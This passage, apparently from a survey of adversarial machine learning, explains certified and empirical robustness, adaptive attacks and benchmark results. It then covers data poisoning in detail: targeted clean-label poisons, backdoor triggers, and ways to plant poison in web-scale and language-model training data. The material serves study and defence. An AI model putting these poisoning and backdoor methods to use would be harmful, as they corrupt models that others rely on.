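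### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, as in the two-class Gaussian example. Suppose $\mu$ has one large coordinate of 1.6 and 900 small ones of 0.04, which keeps its length at 2, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.05. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$ has a clean error of 2.3%. By the $\ell_\infty$ formula, its adversarial risk is $\Phi(0.05 \times 37.6/2 - 2) = \Phi(-1.06)$, or 14.5%.

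The attacker can shift each small coordinate by 0.05, which more than cancels its signal of 0.04. The most robust linear classifier therefore ignores all 900 small coordinates and uses only the large one. Its adversarial risk is $\Phi(0.05 - 1.6)$, or 6.1%, but its clean error is $\Phi(-1.6)$, or 5.5%. Robustness here requires discarding the information that the small coordinates carry about the label. More training data would not help, because this calculation already assumes that the developer knows $\mu$.

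In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the gap on 186 real networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged 8.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same architectures. The average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published papers and model collections, so differences in training methods probably explain part of the gap.

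The gap in clean accuracy between robust and undefended models has narrowed. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. RobustBench's undefended baseline reaches 94.78%, but the robust model was trained with the help of 50 million synthetic images. The best undefended models reach 99.5%.

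### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a better attack won't succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for $\ell_2$ perturbations, with a method that works for any classifier architecture.

The method starts with a base classifier $f$, which the developer usually trains on noisy inputs so that it can cope with noise. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. To certify one input $x$, the developer does the following:

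1. Draw many noise vectors $\eta$ from $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$, run $f$ on each noisy copy $x + \eta$, and count the answers.
2. Call the most frequent class $A$. From the counts, compute a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on its probability, and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of any other class.
3. If $p_A$ is larger than $p_B$, compute the radius
$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$
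where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

If the bounds are correct, $g$ returns $A$ at every point whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than $R$.

To see why, suppose the attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$. The noisy copies then come from a Gaussian centred at $x + \delta$, and $f$ may return $A$ less often. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, the worst case is an $f$ that returns $A$ exactly on one side of a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$. Even then, the probability of $A$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. By the same argument, the probability of any other class is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Class $A$ stays ahead while the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which happens exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

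For example, take $\sigma = 0.5$ on pixel values from 0 to 1, with $p_A = 0.90$ and $p_B = 0.05$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.282$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.05) = -1.645$, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.282 + 1.645) = 0.73.$$

At this distance, both bounds equal 43%, so the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues simplified the procedure by estimating only $p_A$ and setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The resulting guarantee is always valid but can have a smaller radius, in this case 0.64.

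The certificate covers any attack that stays within $R$, even if the attacker knows every weight and has unlimited computing power. It applies only to $g$, and $f$ may still be easy to fool. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. The developer estimates the probabilities from samples, so there is a small chance that the certificate is false, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1% per input.

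The guarantee is much weaker for other norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.73 covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to $0.73/\sqrt{3072} = 0.013$, or about 3.4/255. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so the same radius only covers $\ell_\infty$ changes smaller than half of 1/255. The certificate also doesn't rule out poisoned training data. If poisoning makes $f$ consistently give a wrong answer, that answer can have a large certified radius.

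Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each input. That number of copies limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$, even if $f$ gives the same answer for every copy. A larger $\sigma$ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, their method reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

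A certificate holds whether or not the attacker knows about the defence. Without one, developers have to estimate robustness by running attacks. The test-time attacker acts after the defence is chosen, so someone who has read about the defence can design an attack against it, called an *adaptive attack*. A developer who only tries old adversarial examples, or an unmodified attack, is testing against someone who doesn't know about the defence.

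A defence can stop an attack without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values before classification. A small change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find adversarial examples. Those examples may still exist, and the attacker can look for them with a smooth approximation of the rounding step or with a method that needs no gradients. Silva and Najafirad call defences of this kind gradient masking.

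*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to an attacker, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD withstood the paper's attacks.

Developers then began to run adaptive tests themselves, but often not very well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. This shows that a developer's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that nobody else can. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different mistakes, so some other defences of the period might have withstood attack.

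Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two teams may design different ones for the same defence. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks it combines. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. The settings are fixed, so a developer can't make a defence look better by tuning the attack badly. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), researchers have tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models.

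RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that is reliable only for some kinds of model, so it restricts which defences it accepts. A model should have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure during prediction. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without removing the adversarial examples. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it.

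A defence's measured accuracy on the leaderboard can depend heavily on the choice of attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of four defences from 2019 and 2020 to below 2%. Another defence, which added a neural differential equation to an existing robust model, had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.20% after testers also used adversarial examples made for the existing model. AutoAttack is therefore a useful minimum test, but passing it doesn't prove that a defence works.

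### The best results in 2026

On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the top model on RobustBench in April 2026 was by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% under an adaptive attack. The model by Wu and colleagues, which is not on the leaderboard, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack.

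Papers on ImageNet usually set the budget at 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirmed an accuracy of 62.3% for the networks Swin-L and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L. Both figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse version of Swin-L at 62.12%, but this is an AutoAttack score and could drop under adaptive attacks, as the CIFAR-10 version's score did.

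| Model | Test set and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
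| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

These accuracies are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench also has a certified lower bound of 32.24%. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, which shows how much that certified training method reduced clean accuracy at this perturbation budget.

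Progress has slowed. As of July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, according to Bunzel. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at whether more computing power would help. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula which, for synthetic data of perfect quality, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

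where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the network and dataset became. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their best model used a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. But the 2025 result of 74.97% is only slightly higher than the 2024 one, as the fit would suggest.

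In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best model, and the people also scored about 90%. The researchers estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer match their original labels. If so, the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors, and a perfect score is not a sensible target.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also found that robustness improves slowly with scale, under a different threat model. They tested 36 image models against visible changes such as geometric masks, made without access to the model and with no limit on the perturbation's norm. Attack success rates were about 3 percentage points lower with ten times more training data, and about 13 points lower for models ten times larger. The larger models also tended to have more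 training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why networks are still far less robust than humans. It studies the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space is close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove that dimension determines robustness, since robust training may change both.

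High accuracy within a norm ball also doesn't make a model classify as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The models matched people's choices about half the time, as they had to on average, because each answer agrees with exactly one of them. A better test used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

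Robustness to one attack may not extend to others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

### How much data robust learning needs

The best CIFAR-10 models train on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, although the original training set has only 50,000. One reason may be that learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt and colleagues, proves that for some Gaussian mixtures, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm.

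A version of the two-class example shows how this happens. Let $\mu$ have 10,000 coordinates, all equal to 1, and let the noise in each coordinate have a standard deviation of 6. The learner again averages $y_i x_i$ to estimate $\mu$. With a single training example, the estimate is very noisy in each coordinate, but the errors mostly cancel across coordinates, and the classifier's clean error is about 0.3%. Now let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.25. The attacker knows the learner's estimate and can exploit every error in it at once, so the errors no longer cancel. The error under attack is about 72% with one training example and about 0.6% with five.

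The gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates take only two values, as the pixels of MNIST digits nearly do. For these inputs, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value can be robust after training on a single example. Image experiments still suggest that extra data helps. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the training data was synthetic. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so much of the benefit wasn't specific to robustness.

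A more general question is whether a given family of classifiers can be learned robustly at all. In ordinary learning, the answer depends on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can label three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but can't label any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. A family with finite VC dimension is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution. The learner can pick a classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

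Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, but that the learner may need to return a classifier from outside the family. A *proper* learner must return a member of the family, while an *improper* learner may return something else, such as a majority vote among several members. They constructed a family with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has. Each training example stands for a whole set of perturbed inputs, and classifiers that are robust on the same training examples can still differ in robustness on new ones. Their improper learner trains several classifiers on small samples and combines their votes, so the result can be right even where some of the classifiers are wrong.

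The theorem guarantees only that a finite number of examples is enough. The number in the proof can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the method assumes the learner can find classifiers with no robust errors on a small sample. For deep networks, finding such classifiers is the min-max problem that adversarial training solves only approximately.

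## What an attacker can do by corrupting training data

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing assume that the training data are uncorrupted. An attacker can violate this assumption by inserting, altering or removing training examples.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let $\mathcal{B}(S)$ be the collection of training sets that the attacker's budget allows, such as all those that differ from the clean set $S$ in at most 1% of their examples. An attacker who wants the highest possible standard risk solves

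$$\max_{S'\in\mathcal{B}(S)} R(\theta(S')) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(S') \in \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S'}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The inner problem is ordinary training on $S'$, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of $S'$. The attacker doesn't know $P$, so in practice they replace $R$ with the average loss on a separate validation set.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, expresses other goals in the same form by changing the outer objective. To cause an error on one chosen input, the attacker looks for an $S'$ such that a model trained on it mislabels that input but still does well on the validation set. For a backdoor, the attacker wants the model to mislabel any input that contains the trigger.

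This problem is harder than a test-time attack because $\theta$ is no longer fixed and each candidate $S'$ can require a new round of training. Poison examples also interact, so several that work well alone may work badly together. With deep networks, the same $S'$ can produce different models because training starts from random weights. If the attacker can only flip labels, the choices are discrete, and Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

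### How attackers approximate the best poison

For simple models, calculus gives the effect of a small change without retraining. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\theta$ is zero. If the attacker moves a poison input $x_c$ slightly, $\theta$ has to shift to make the gradient zero again. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_c} = -\frac{1}{|S'|}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\theta; x_c, y_c)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_c},$$

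where $y_c$ is the poison example's label and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Together with the gradient of the validation loss, this shows the attacker which way to move $x_c$. But $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with ten million weights, that makes $10^{14}$ entries, far too many to invert directly.

Attackers of deep networks therefore use approximations. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates how the loss on a test input would change if one training example counted slightly more. According to Cinà and colleagues, poisoning with influence functions is equivalent to following the gradient above. *MetaPoison* (2020) uses meta-learning to approximate the two-level problem, following training for only a few steps. Other attacks choose poison whose training gradient points in the same direction as the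 gradient that would produce the desired error.

An attacker who lacks the developer's data or model can optimise the poison against a substitute model, as in a transfer attack at test time. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes poison images designed to transfer to unknown networks. Like PGD at test time, all these methods give only a lower bound on the possible harm, because a more harmful poison may exist.

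### What the attacker can change

Adding examples is often the easiest way to corrupt training data. An outsider usually can't edit a company's training set, but can send the company spam or submit files to a service that collects malware. Altering an example requires control of its source, such as the website that hosts an image. Someone who controls a source can also delete examples by taking them offline. Some attackers change a few examples a lot, and others change every example slightly.

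An attacker who can add or alter training examples may not control their labels. Malware analysts often take their labels from antivirus programs, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so whoever submits a file doesn't choose its label. Clean-label poisoning doesn't require that control, since every altered example keeps its correct label.

The two-class Gaussian example shows how much these capabilities differ. With enough clean data, the developer's average of $y_i x_i$ is almost exactly $\mu$, which has length 2, and the classifier's error is 2.3%. Now the attacker replaces 1% of the examples with points for which $yx$ lies $D$ units from the origin in the opposite direction. One such point is an input at distance $D$ on the $-1$ side, labelled $+1$. Measured along $\mu$, the average becomes

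$$0.99\times 2 - 0.01\times D = 1.98 - 0.01D,$$

which is negative once $D$ is more than 198. The classifier then gives the opposite answer on every input, so it errs wherever it used to be right, and its error is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. The attacker doesn't even need 1%. In a training set of $n$ examples, a single one more than $2(n-1)$ units away reverses the classifier.

With less freedom, the same 1% budget does much less damage:

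| Change to 1% of the training data | Error on clean test data |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Delete any examples | 2.3% |
| Flip the labels of any examples | 2.3% |
| Move inputs 1,980 units at right angles to $\mu$, with correct labels | 42% |
| Move inputs more than 198 units, with wrong labels | 97.7% |

Deletions and label flips have almost no effect because clean points lie close together along any one direction. Even an attacker who picks the most useful examples must flip about 32% of all labels to reverse the classifier. A clean-label attacker can place inputs anywhere, but must give each one the more likely label for its position. These points never move the average backwards along $\mu$, so the attacker can turn the classifier towards a right angle with $\mu$ but cannot reverse it. The classifier's error approaches 50% as the attacker places the inputs farther away.

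### Discarding outliers

The developer can remove most of this power by discarding unusually distant examples. If the inputs have 100 dimensions, a clean input has a length of about 10, and almost none is longer than 13. If the developer discards every input longer than 13, the poisoned 1% can move the average by at most $0.01\times 13 = 0.13$, while the clean 99% contribute 1.98. Even if the attacker chooses the worst possible direction, the error rises only from 2.28% to 2.30%. To reverse the classifier, the attacker needs to poison more than 13.3% of the data.

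This simple rule is weaker in high dimensions, where clean inputs are longer. With 10,000 dimensions, the cutoff has to be about 103. An attacker with 1% of the data can then raise the error to 4.4%, and one with more than 1.9% can reverse the classifier.

The developer should also base the cutoff on a number that poison can't easily change, such as the median length. A rule that discards points more than three standard deviations from the mean can fail, because an attacker who controls 10% of the data can put all of their points at one distant location. This increases the standard deviation enough that the rule keeps the poison.

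Vassilev and colleagues describe several practical defences of this type. Some remove outliers before training, while others use a trimmed loss, which ignores the examples the model fits worst. Another tests each example and rejects it if adding it makes the model less accurate. Some defences have proven guarantees, but a filter without one may fail against an attacker who knows its rule.

### Lowering accuracy overall

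The earliest attacks aimed to make a system useless. In 2008, for example, researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, so the filter began to block legitimate messages.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradients to design a training image that would make a linear support vector machine worse at telling two handwritten digits apart. The attacker knew the algorithm and all 100 training images, and could add one image with a chosen label. The attack started with a copy of a digit from one class and gave it the other class's label. It then changed the pixels step by step to raise the loss on 500 validation images, refitting the classifier after each step. In the runs shown in the paper, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than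 the original mislabelled digit caused.

For a linear classifier, the validation loss can grow without limit as the poisoned example moves farther away, much as in the averaging example, so Biggio and colleagues had to restrict how far it could go. Their result shows that one example can matter a great deal in a small training set, but not what one image could do among 60,000. Even with 100 training images, the results varied widely between random samples.

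Deep networks appear harder to damage in this way. The clean-label attacks in a 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues needed control of a large share of the training data, and the survey left open whether such attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practice. A large drop in accuracy is also easy to notice on a clean validation set.

### Causing one chosen error

A more discreet attacker changes the model's output on a single input and leaves its other outputs alone. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to block one particular email from a competitor. The retailer can't perturb that email at test time, but it can send other emails that may end up in the training data.

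An attacker who controls labels can simply add the target input with the wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do it with correct labels when the developer reuses an existing network and retrains only its last layer. Let $f(x)$ be the features that the network passes to that layer. To make the model call a target fish $t$ a dog, the attacker starts from a dog photograph $b$ and computes the poison image

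$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\|x-b\|_2^2.$$

The first term gives the image nearly the same features as the fish. The second keeps it looking like the original dog, so a human annotator labels it "dog". When the last layer learns to classify the poison as a dog, its decision boundary rotates, and the fish usually ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. The attacker knew the network's weights but not the training images. They attacked 1,099 different targets, using one poison image for each, and succeeded every time. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier attack that used influence functions had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

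The perfect score was partly due to a favourable setting. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poison image no longer worked, because the earlier layers learned to separate its features from the target's. They then used 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and the network mistook a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time.

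The network in those experiments started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* later demonstrated clean-label attacks on deep networks that start from random weights. Both attacks hardly change overall accuracy, so a defence that checks whether each example lowers it is unlikely to catch them.

In a subpopulation attack, the attacker tries to cause errors on a whole group of similar inputs, a goal between a single error and general damage. Cinà and colleagues report that one such method needed less computation than earlier targeted attacks but didn't work equally well on every group.

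### Backdoors

A backdoor lets the attacker cause errors on many inputs, including ones that didn't exist at training time. The attacker usually adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to some training images and gives those images a chosen wrong label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, but behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested data poisoning on a detector for US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. They added images of stop signs that carried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained detector mistook 90.3% to 94.2% of altered stop signs for speed-limit signs, depending on which mark was used. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. It also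 misread a real stop sign that had a yellow Post-it note stuck to it.

In this experiment the attacker ran the training and could adjust its settings, as a dishonest cloud provider might, which is more power than data poisoning alone gives. The method still worked by adding poisoned examples, and Cinà and colleagues describe later backdoor attacks in which the attacker controls only some of the data.

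Vassilev and colleagues' point that backdoors require control of both training and test data is visible in another experiment by Gu and colleagues, where the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong answer:

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Poisoned | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The square alone cost 8 percentage points, and the poison alone cost 3.6. Together they left almost no correct answers.

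In the Gaussian example, the same result can be calculated exactly. Every input gets an extra coordinate that is always 0 in clean data, like a corner pixel that is always dark. The attacker takes 1% of the training examples, all from the $-1$ class, sets this coordinate to 30 and changes their labels to $+1$. The average of $yx$ then has a weight of $0.01\times 30 = 0.3$ on the new coordinate and is $0.98\mu$ on the others. Clean inputs have 0 in the new coordinate, so the error on them stays at 2.3%.

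When the attacker sets the coordinate to 30 in a test input, the score rises by $0.3\times 30 = 9$. Scores for the $-1$ class normally have a mean of $-3.92$ and a standard deviation of 1.96, so the classifier now answers $+1$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{9-3.92}{1.96}\right) = \Phi(2.59) = 99.5\%.$$

If the training data were clean, the new coordinate would have a weight of 0 and the trigger would do nothing.

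Discarding training inputs longer than 13 limits the trigger to about 8 in the training data, but the attacker can use a larger value at test time. A value of 100 produces an error of 98% unless the developer also filters test inputs.

The attacker may need very little control over test data. For example, they may only need to wear the sunglasses that served as the trigger for a face-recognition system. If the trigger is a common phrase, ordinary users may type it themselves, so the attacker doesn't need test-time access. The attack then resembles subpopulation poisoning, since it affects a group of natural inputs.

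### Can attackers reach real training data?

Crude poisoning has already happened. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users in 2016, and extremists mislabelled pictures of portable ovens to corrupt Google's image search. Both systems learned from the public, so people could poison them without optimising the data they supplied.

The large datasets used to train modern models also draw on the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains can choose the images that later users download from it, although the captions in the list stay the same. For \$60, the researchers could have controlled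 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains to count downloads but served no poisoned data. To measure the possible harm, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of trials. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already used the method against two of the datasets and found none.

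Carlini and colleagues described a different weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, but noted that bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure much lower.

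Both attacks have fairly simple countermeasures. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image, so that users can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now do this. However, this check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order or hold each copy back while editors remove vandalism.

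Text offers a broader way in, because many websites accept comments from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a language model's training data. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 3.4% of pages had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the later quality filters. The overall chance is therefore

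$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. An attacker who wanted to get 250 documents into the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so their estimate may not account for protections that block automated comments. Advertisements would not work because their content didn't appear in the extracted text.

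An attacker who corrupts training data may not have a lasting effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on text in which 0.1% of the tokens, or word pieces, favoured one company over a rival. The model preferred that company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without the poison. After further training on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, the figure was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The remaining effect was generally smaller in larger models.

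Researchers have found deliberately bad text in these collections. Some opponents of generative AI run tools that feed web crawlers endless generated pages or subtly wrong text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. They also ran code from one of the tools through a public filtering procedure. Although 66.5% of the samples contained errors such as broken logic or invented facts, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters mostly checked the code's format, not its correctness. The study traced the documents only as far as the datasets, so it doesn't show that they changed any deployed model's behaviour.

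## How much poisoned data it takes, and which defences carry guarantees

The real-data attacks described so far poisoned between 0.00025% and about 1% of a dataset. In the 1980s, learning theorists expressed the most corruption any learner could withstand as a fraction of the data. Recent experiments on language models suggest that, for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than the fraction.

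### The classical limit

In 1985 Leslie Valiant, who had introduced PAC learning a year earlier, proposed a model of corrupted data called *malicious noise*. Each time the learner asks for a training example, it gets a correct one with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise, with probability $\eta$, an adversary chooses both the input and the label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

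Valiant suspected that learning might be feasible only when $\eta$ is very low. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, confirmed this. For almost any family of classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ on every distribution once $\eta$ reaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner is aiming for, and the attacker's budget is $\eta$.

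The proof uses two rules that the learner can't tell apart. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose only two inputs occur: $u$, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $v$, with probability $\varepsilon$. Both rules label $u$ as 1, but one labels $v$ as 1 and the other labels it as 0. A learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of $\varepsilon$, which is too high.

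Whenever the adversary chooses a training example, it supplies $v$ with the wrong label. The learner sees $v$ with the right label with probability $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and with the wrong label with probability $\eta$. The two probabilities are equal when $\eta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The training data then look the same whichever rule is correct, so collecting more doesn't help.

For a target error of 10%, the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or 9.1%. Out of 1,100 training examples, the adversary supplies about 100. The learner sees about 900 copies of $u$, 100 copies of $v$ with the label 1 and 100 copies of $v$ with the label 0. If random mistakes had flipped 9.1% of the labels instead, only about one copy of $v$ in eleven would be wrong, and a majority vote would reveal the rule. Given enough data, learners can tolerate random label flips at any rate below 50%. The adversary does more harm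 because it can concentrate all its examples on $v$, the input whose label determines the rule.

The limit assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomising the answers can roughly halve the guaranteed error of about $\eta/(1-\eta)$. In the example, a model that answers $v$ by tossing a coin has an error of 5% whichever rule is correct. Blanc also showed that a model without randomness can do about as well if no single input is as common as $v$, as is often true of photographs, which rarely repeat exactly.

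A poisoner can be stronger than this adversary. Under malicious noise, the adversary replaces randomly selected examples, and Diochnos treats this randomness as the main difference between noise and poisoning. Under *nasty noise*, the attacker sees the finished training set and chooses which fraction $\eta$ to change. The best guaranteed error for a model without randomness is then about $2\eta$, or 10% when 5% of the data is corrupted, compared with 5.3% under malicious noise. For example, if $v$ makes up 10% of the data, the attacker can relabel half of its copies so that the learner cannot tell which label is correct.

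These limits are for the worst-case distribution, and many distributions are much less vulnerable to poisoning. In the two-class Gaussian example with 100 dimensions, a simple length cutoff made 1% poisoned data almost harmless.

### A fixed number of documents

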